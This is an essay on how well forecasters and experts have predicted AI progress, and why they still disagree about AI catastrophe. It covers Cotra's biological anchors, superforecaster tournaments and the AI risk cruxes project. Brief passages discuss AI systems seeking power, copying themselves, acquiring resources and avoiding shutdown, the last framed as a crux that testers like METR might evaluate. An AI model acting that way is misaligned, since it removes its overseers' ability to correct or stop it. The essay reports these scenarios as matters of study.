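The argument that a language model's errors accumulate over a long answer assumes that the model can never notice and repair a mistake. On that assumption, a model that errs on one token in a thousand has a 37% chance of getting a 1,000-token answer right and almost no chance with a 10,000-token answer. But the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes complete 14 of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Tasks that long normally require many tokens. Either the model's error rate is tiny or it corrects its mistakes, and the argument is weak in both cases.

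LeCun's conclusion could still hold after that loss, because his points about planning and the physical world are separate. But both of these points come from the theory that intelligence requires an internal model of the world that predicting text cannot provide. If language models learn such a model, from text or from the further training they now receive, both points become much weaker.

LeCun also doubts catastrophe for another reason. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine could be intelligent without having that drive. This argument would hold even if language models reached human-level intelligence. Bostrom would answer that a machine needs no such drive, because power is useful for almost any goal. The disagreement is therefore about whether machines will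 pursue goals in a way that makes power worth seeking, and LeCun's claims about the limits of text do not resolve it.

In a podcast interview in early 2022, LeCun said that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3, if trained only on text, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun still holds the broader view, and left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models. He can fairly say that describing a table correctly is not the same as understanding it, but this defence is harder to check than his original prediction. The claim that language models *cannot* reach human-level intelligence is also absolute, and a theory that has failed one of its clearest tests doesn't support that much confidence.

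The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They give reasons from several fields:

- Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.
- Engineers can limit, monitor and audit a system without making its goals perfect.
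- Customers and regulators penalise unsafe products.
- A more intelligent system doesn't automatically have more power.

This support is more varied than in the other three texts. If regulators were ineffective, for example, slow adoption could still prevent a disaster. But most of these reasons are strongest when people have time to notice and correct problems. Carlsmith also expects people to respond to early failures, and thinks this could well be enough to avoid catastrophe. He adds that it is less likely to work if AI capabilities improve very rapidly, perhaps because AI systems increasingly do the research. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that fast progress in laboratories doesn't force anyone else to adopt the results quickly. That reply is strong for mass unemployment, which requires widespread adoption, but weaker for a system that might do serious harm from inside the company that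 built it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make some predictions that would count against their view if wrong. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In late 2025 they also wrote a joint article with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress is fast and dangerous. Both sides agreed that very strong general AI would not be a normal technology if people developed and deployed it soon, which makes clear where Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis stops applying. But the two give no probability of catastrophe, and have argued elsewhere that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. This avoids false precision, but it also means nobody can score them on how likely catastrophe is, the question that divides them from the pessimists.

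By these tests, pessimists and sceptics both vary in how much they rely on one theory. Bostrom and LeCun each depend more on a single account of how intelligence works, while Carlsmith is the most explicit about uncertainty and Narayanan and Kapoor have the most varied support. Even Narayanan and Kapoor's case has an assumption that, if wrong, could weaken several of their reasons.

### Several models with one faulty input

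Shared assumptions are easy to miss when an author appears to use many models. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when people would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | How much computation training would take | Weight |
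|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much as a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Enough to train a roughly brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Enough to train a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Enough to train a roughly brain-sized network on tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
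| Long horizon | Enough to train a roughly brain-sized network on tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | As much as all animal brains performed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors | 10% |

The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander found that the choice of anchors had hardly mattered, since keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the answer. The forecast looked very robust by the test of removing one line of support at a time.

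But each anchor gave only an amount of computation. To turn it into a date, Cotra also had to forecast how fast "effective compute" would grow, which is the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. If a model needs R times the effective compute available today, and the supply multiplies by g every year, the wait in years is:

log R / log g

Alexander reports that Cotra expected compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, while the actual figure was about 10.7. Using the actual figure cuts the wait for transformative AI from 14 years to 8 if it needs a hundred million times the compute available in 2020, and from 27 years to 15 if it needs a million billion times as much. These calculations assume constant growth, which Cotra's model did not. But they show that averaging across estimates of the compute needed could not correct the error, because the wrong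 growth rate lengthened every wait by the same proportion.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. That estimate relied mainly on a single paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, or improved by about 68% a year. Cotra lowered that rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on a broad task. Later research found that progress is much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

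Readers could have spotted the mistake in advance. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least thought. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted that admission and warned that the elaborate model might depend on one or two inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noted that Cotra had entered such inputs as single numbers rather than ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

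Alexander's explanation is mostly convincing, but it blames the faulty input slightly too much. He says that putting newer data into Tom Davidson's successor model moves its date for AGI (AI that can do roughly everything people can) to 2030. John Crox made that calculation in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, where the newer growth rates alone moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a separate estimate that AI systems in 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

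*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* makes a deeper objection, that averaging several estimates helps only if the process producing them is sound. Nearly all the computation counted in the evolution anchor, for example, was done by nematodes (tiny worms), which probably had little to do with how human intelligence evolved. If an economist's forecast for next year included a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of help from aliens, it wouldn't be trustworthy just because the two cancelled out. This objection is a good reason to look harder at the other anchors, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. The largest error measured so far was in the growth rate.

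The corrected growth rate is itself uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, but puts the recent figure at 16 to 60 times. A commenter replied that the higher figure depends on a few models whose developers had used computation very inefficiently. It would be a mistake to make the whole argument depend on a new number and then stop questioning it.

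A better response is to ask which conclusions need the fewest assumptions. For example, Holden Karnofsky pointed out on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI models would probably become comparable in size to the human brain within a decade or so. That claim needs far fewer assumptions than predicting when transformative AI will arrive.

Cotra has also been unusually open about errors. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and listed the reasons, including having put little thought into the original growth forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI systems would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take people 24 hours. Within about two months, Cotra had publicly called that much too conservative and raised the figure to over 100 hours. Quick revisions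 like these make Cotra's later forecasts easier to trust.

### The style of a text and the style of its author

The tests above describe only what Bostrom, Carlsmith, LeCun, Narayanan, Kapoor and Cotra wrote. No known study has measured their cognitive styles. Carlsmith says at the start of his report that he is examining only one of many ways to worry about AI, so the report's focus on one theory doesn't show that he has only one.

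Advocates benefit from arguing a single clear thesis, which makes it even harder to infer how they think from what they write. Suppose half of all experts are hedgehogs, and nine in ten hedgehogs write essays with one big thesis. If seven in ten foxes also do so because readers want a clear message, such an essay raises the chance that its author is a hedgehog only from 50% to 56%. If just two in ten foxes wrote that way, the chance would be 82%. An author's private notes or answers to unexpected questions would therefore be better evidence than a manifesto.

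Prominent experts may also not be typical, since the media tend to prefer hedgehogs. If one expert in five is a hedgehog, and hedgehogs are four times as likely as foxes to become well known, half of the well-known experts will be hedgehogs. This could happen among both pessimists and sceptics. So even if all the famous pessimists were hedgehogs, that would be weak evidence about the less famous experts who agree with them.

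People in these debates also choose whom they talk to partly because of shared beliefs. Carlsmith writes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily" selected for being concerned about it, and that he is too. In 2022 Cotra described constantly hearing that the original forecast was too late and rarely that it was too early, although most people outside that circle would have said the opposite. Agreement within such a group is weaker evidence than it appears, because the members may have joined for the same reasons. Groups of sceptics can have this problem too.

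Explanations of an author's conclusions by their motives are hard to test. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have kept both Cotra's dates and Carlsmith's 5% within a range that sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that Cotra had used the only suitable study of algorithmic progress available and that most other inputs were right. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 revision had changed about five other things, so the model had left plenty of room for judgment, but conceded that the social pressure theory is hard to disprove. Another commenter had found that adjusting for people's supposed motives, instead of looking at their statements and track record, was "actively misleading".

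### When style should lower trust

An author's thinking style matters most to readers who cannot judge the argument and have to rely on the author's estimate. If they have good evidence that the author is a hedgehog, they should give that estimate less weight and other people's estimates more. The adjustment should usually be modest, because self-rated style only weakly predicted accuracy in the forecasting tournaments.

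Readers who can follow the argument need to know less about its author. Suppose an engineer who blames every accident on metal fatigue says that a bridge has a 90% chance of collapsing this year. That habit is a good reason to doubt the 90%. But if the engineer also has a photograph of a crack, somebody should inspect the bridge, whatever the engineer's habits.

A hedgehog may be right about what would follow from some condition but wrong about how likely the condition is. Suppose a pessimist argues that there would be a 90% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI systems sought power, and is 95% sure that they will. That gives a risk of about 86% from power-seeking. A reader who accepts the 90% figure but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the systems will seek power would put the risk at 18%. Likewise, a reader could agree with a sceptic that slow adoption would keep AI under control but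 be much less sure that adoption will be slow.

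## How generalists and AI specialists forecast AI progress

Almost all the evidence on thinking style comes from political forecasting. Enough forecasts about AI have now resolved to allow a partial check of whether the same habits help there. The check is indirect, because the studies compare superforecasters with specialists and did not sort either group into foxes and hedgehogs.

Superforecasters earn the name through accuracy, whatever their style of thinking. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of them finished in the top 2% in some year of the IARPA tournament, and that the others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical forecasting. Accurate forecasters in the IARPA tournament tended to check past cases and acknowledge objections, so superforecasters probably do both more than most people. Their record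 on AI is therefore a guide to how well those habits work in forecasting AI, but only a rough one, because some superforecasters may use one method for everything and some AI researchers may be foxes.

### Four results that forecasters thought unlikely

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute published an accuracy study that September. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that came about.

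| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

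The experts did better on every row, though they also thought each result unlikely. How strongly this favours them depends on whether the four results are independent. The MATH result favours the experts by 21.4 to 9.3, or 2.3 to 1. If the results are independent, the ratios for all four can be multiplied, which gives about 65 to 1. But language models were improving at many things at once, and anyone who expected that would have done well on all four. If the results count as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

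Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

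The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. They may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect a lot from technology in their own field.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats five in six. Even the median did not beat the trend formula. Expertise and forecasting skill did help, since educated members of the public with neither scored 1.82 standard deviations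 below the median participant. But accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk.

### Information and effort

Some of the experts' advantage on AI may have come from knowing recent news. In the first round of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva, a Google model, raised the record from 7% to 50% in July 2022, around the time first-round forecasts were due. In *AI forecasting two years in*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) notes that the experts may have done better because they heard about Minerva in time. One participant commented on the post that they had known GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did and had declined to forecast that question. Such information can make a specialist more accurate than a generalist even if both think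 the same way.

The effort forecasters put in also matters. Starting in 2021, Steinhardt paid generalist forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict benchmark scores. After the first year, he thought that AI experts had underestimated progress even more than the generalists. A year later the experts looked better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as machine-learning researchers improving their calibration, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Steinhardt's first impression of the experts came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were formal numbers with small rewards for accuracy.

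Steinhardt also made two forecasts in July 2022, for the best MATH and MMLU scores a year later. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predicted ranges, both close to the middle. He ranked himself about level with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, followed by the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind's. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models' methods would already give 74.2%.

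His reasoning for MATH was fox-like. He looked at the overall trend, then separately listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each could add. His list left out one source, which was that newer models would train on more data. Two questions are too few to establish that his method works, but they show a specialist forecasting well without relying on a single line of argument.

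### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A larger set of forecasts comes from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress about a year ahead. Most found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025.

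| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
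| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were enthusiasts, but their benchmark forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. They greatly underestimated revenue and greatly overestimated public concern. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Cotra came third. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later.

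People outside that circle underestimated progress much more. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed 339 experts every month since mid-2025, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and panel member, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the score had reached 94% by September 2026.

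Overall, the panel's superforecasters gave slightly lower forecasts than its experts, but the two groups mostly agreed. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar forecasts to one another, so technical training apparently made little difference.

AI researchers could be badly wrong about their own subject. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on par with the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

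Another of the panel's misses was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter objected that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and earlier models had between them already solved three. That caution about small tests is fair, but Todd gives the best score by the end of 2025 as 53%, which is harder to attribute to a couple of lucky answers.

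### Who came closest

Todd compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18.

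*2025 in AI predictions* reports worse results for the leaders and other enthusiasts. It evaluates 12 predictions about 2025. The only one that was clearly right came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said that no single AI system would solve more than four of a list of difficult tasks. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human was mostly false. So was the forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The post notes that the predictions are a convenience sample, and that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

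The two verdicts differ partly because Todd gives credit for predictions that come true late. Tetlock's experts also defended their forecasts by saying that only the timing was wrong, but a forecasting tournament would score those forecasts as misses. Still, predicting something that takes three times as long as expected is a smaller error than predicting for 2030 something that happens in 2026. Company leaders may also forecast well, whatever their cognitive style, because they see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones. They also benefit when investors believe their forecasts.

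Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank 7 and electricity ranks 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

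That resembles the readiness to update that distinguished Tetlock's foxes. But the superforecasters had started lower, so they had further to move. Their new forecasts may also be too cautious. They expected AI to manage tasks of 3.5 hours at that success rate by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

### Whether one theory won

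One reading of these results is that a hedgehog's theory beat a fox's caution. The theory is that more computing power yields more capable models. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits the best AI forecasters with an advantage gained "simply by taking log-linear graphs seriously even if they sound sci-fi". A log-linear graph plots results against the logarithm of some input, so that each tenfold increase in the input adds the same amount to the result. In its simplest form, with C for computing power and a and b for constants fitted to past data:

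score = a + b × log₁₀ C

If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points to the score, and computing power grows fourfold a year, the score rises by about 6 points every year, which looks like a straight line on a graph.

Several results fit this reading. Steinhardt found that the gains on MMLU came mainly from larger models trained on more data. On Cybench, forecasters who guessed too low often ignored the trend and argued that the problems were hard, or that companies would be reluctant to publish alarming scores. These arguments made their forecasts worse. Todd made a similar mistake after progress sped up in 2024. It was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

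Extending a trend doesn't require a theory of why it exists. Someone who has never heard of scaling can notice that scores have risen 6 points a year and predict another 6. This is an outside-view method, and in Tetlock's study extrapolation formulas were more accurate than both foxes and hedgehogs. The trend formula also did well in the XPT, across subjects unrelated to computing power.

The theory and the trend give different forecasts only when the growth of computing power changes. If that growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year in the example above, the theory would predict a rise of 3 points, while the trend would still predict 6. None of these studies used such a change to distinguish the two.

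Believing the theory was not enough to forecast well either. Cotra's biological-anchors forecast relied on computing power throughout and still predicted dates that were much too late. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters who argued that companies were working hard to raise their scores predicted too much progress. On MATH, Steinhardt's reasoning implied that a larger and better-trained model would account for only about 6 points of an 18-point gain. His main explanation for the rest was that researchers had trained the model to write out its solutions step by step.

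The theory has also become broader. In March 2025, Todd expected progress from four sources: training on more text, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), giving models longer to think, and building software that lets them act as agents. All four have kept working. A supporter of scaling can count most of these as uses of computing power, but someone who believed only in larger models and more text would have missed much of the acceleration. If the theory expands to include whatever worked, its success is less impressive. But Todd published his list in advance, and a forecaster who tracks four causes of progress is thinking partly like a fox.

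Choosing winners afterwards also biases the comparison. People remember the forecasters who extrapolated trends that continued, while equally confident forecasters who expected too much progress in 2025 appear mainly in lists of failed predictions. A fair test would record everyone's theory and forecasts beforehand, then score all the forecasts. The AI Digest survey comes closest, and its more aggressive forecasters had no advantage. It didn't record how many theories each forecaster used, so it can't show whether hedgehogs or foxes did better.

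### Forecasts about people

Nardo's own examples suggest that success with the graphs does not extend far into politics or culture. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a detailed story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions mostly held up. It described chatbots that would learn to write notes to themselves as they reasoned and then act as agents, and it gave roughly the right size for the largest training run of 2024. Its political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Kokotajlo had expected AI propaganda to surge, AI persuasion to shift people's political views, and the internet to split into separate ideological worlds. Similarly, the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are roughly on track, but it wrongly predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026.

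This differs from Tetlock's result, in which hedgehogs forecast worst inside their own specialty. A likely reason is that AI capability has followed unusually steady trends, whereas Tetlock's specialists were forecasting politics. Benchmark questions also resolve quickly and have clear answers, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Todd corrected two methodological errors by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

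Many disputes about AI risk depend on what governments, companies and voters will do. Nardo's examples include whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, and how the public will respond to a serious accident. Nobody can answer these questions from a graph of model scores, and they are much closer to the questions on which foxes beat hedgehogs. If someone predicted the FrontierMath score correctly, that is some reason to trust their forecasts about next year's models, but much less reason to trust their forecasts of how Congress will react to them.

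## Why forecasters still disagree about AI catastrophe

Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how people respond to AI, and nobody can yet score forecasts of either the outcome or the response. The largest set of such forecasts comes from the XPT. After months of argument, the experts in that tournament still estimated the risk that AI will wipe out humanity to be about eight times higher than the superforecasters did.

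### How the tournament asked about extinction

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the organisers spent about six months defining their questions (Rodriguez and Harris, *#200*, 2024). They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts throughout, and the organisers gave cash prizes to those whose comments their teammates found most useful.

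A small payment for accuracy gives forecasters little incentive if it arrives in 2100. So on long-run questions, the organisers also asked people to predict what superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded accurate predictions, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger and his colleagues had tested it on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public. People who predicted superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups beat people with no incentive. But because the method rewards knowing what others think, it can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

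Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median answers to the AI questions at the end of the tournament.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

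The two groups' estimates of 1% and 6% are for extinction from all causes combined, though some accounts give them as estimates for AI alone. The tournament must have had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, but some accounts reverse the two numbers.

### How little the argument changed

Before seeing anyone else's forecast, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and AI experts put it at 6%. By the end of the study, the experts had halved their estimate to 3%, but the superforecasters had also lowered theirs, to 0.38%, moving away from the experts' view. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's view.

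The tournament was an imperfect test of persuasion. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks those who left would have changed their minds little anyway, but this is hard to check. A participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one forecast and then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Karger also describes unproductive exchanges in which experts cited the estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and superforecasters replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

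### Why a good record doesn't settle the question

The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions that have resolved and their estimates of various long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero. If skill at forecasting carried over to catastrophe, the most accurate participants should have leaned towards one view of the risk.

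This undermines the argument that the superforecasters' lower figure for extinction is probably right because they forecast well. It equally undermines the argument that the experts must be right about extinction because they did better on AI benchmarks.

One reason for the missing correlation is that people who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the next few years. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference in their short-run forecasts. If two people both give a benchmark result a 40% chance, the result can't show which is right about 2100. Karger compares the problem to telling a flat line from the beginning of an exponential curve.

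A correlation near zero doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless here. There were only 38 questions, several not about AI, and most participants were fairly good forecasters, which makes any link harder to detect. But anyone who says the best forecasters have settled the matter needs other evidence. One commenter on the institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a very strong record, gives higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that community ties might explain the difference.

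Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, seems to favour the lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, far below the 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

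### The trouble with very small probabilities

Even waiting until 2100 might not do much to settle the disagreement. If humanity survives, the forecaster who said 0.38% will have given that outcome a 99.62% chance, and the one who said 3% will have given it 97%. That favours the first forecaster by only about 1.03 to 1, so someone who began with no preference between them should end up 50.7% confident in the lower forecast. It would take more than 110 independent cases, all without an extinction, to favour it by 20 to 1. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written by the institute's own researchers, describes forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with this task, because feedback is slow and good short-run indicators are hard to find.

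It is also unclear how literally to take the numbers. The organisers surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When the organisers showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. Some people may have picked the lowest number on offer. When the organisers removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained.

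Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then raised her estimate to one in 70,000 after hearing that lightning kills about one in 300,000. The actual figure is roughly one in 50,000.

At the time of the interview, nobody had repeated the public experiment with superforecasters or AI experts. The effect is probably smaller in these groups because they have more practice with probabilities, or firmer views. But even a much smaller effect could matter for an eightfold disagreement.

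### A smaller group, with more time

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project gave people more time to argue and covered only AI. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

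The sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued online and met on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

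Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. They proposed and examined about 40, most of them due to resolve by 2030. For each crux, a forecaster estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was yes and if it was no.

In one of the institute's examples, a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and gives a reassuring development a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecaster's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25%, since someone who expects to be less worried later should be less worried already. But the forecaster expects the estimate to move up or down by about 7.5 percentage points on average.

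Resolving a crux can bring two people's forecasts closer together if they disagree about how likely it is. The best crux for this purpose was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said that such a conclusion would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without one, the concerned group would worry less. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points, or about 5%.

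That figure may understate how much people will learn by 2030. It covers one crux at a time, and several surprises in the same direction could have a larger effect. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, so nobody could ask about them all. People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. The wording of the questions matters too. A commenter on the report asked whether "avoiding being deactivated" meant renting servers from several cloud companies or breaking into secure private ones, which would be much harder.

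The participants understood each other's arguments fairly well and could summarise them, but they disagreed about what kind of reasoning to trust. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. Each group also said it would change its mind if its own peers did, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and AI safety researchers for the concerned group. Neither group cared nearly as much about the views of the other's experts. The institute thinks this is probably because people would assume that trusted colleagues had learned something new, though they may also want to agree with friends.

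Participants in projects like this often fail to converge, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

The two sides disagreed less about what to do. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." In the XPT, Hadshar's colleagues asked superforecasters and experts to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different disasters, and both groups gave AI the largest share.

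### Rival explanations

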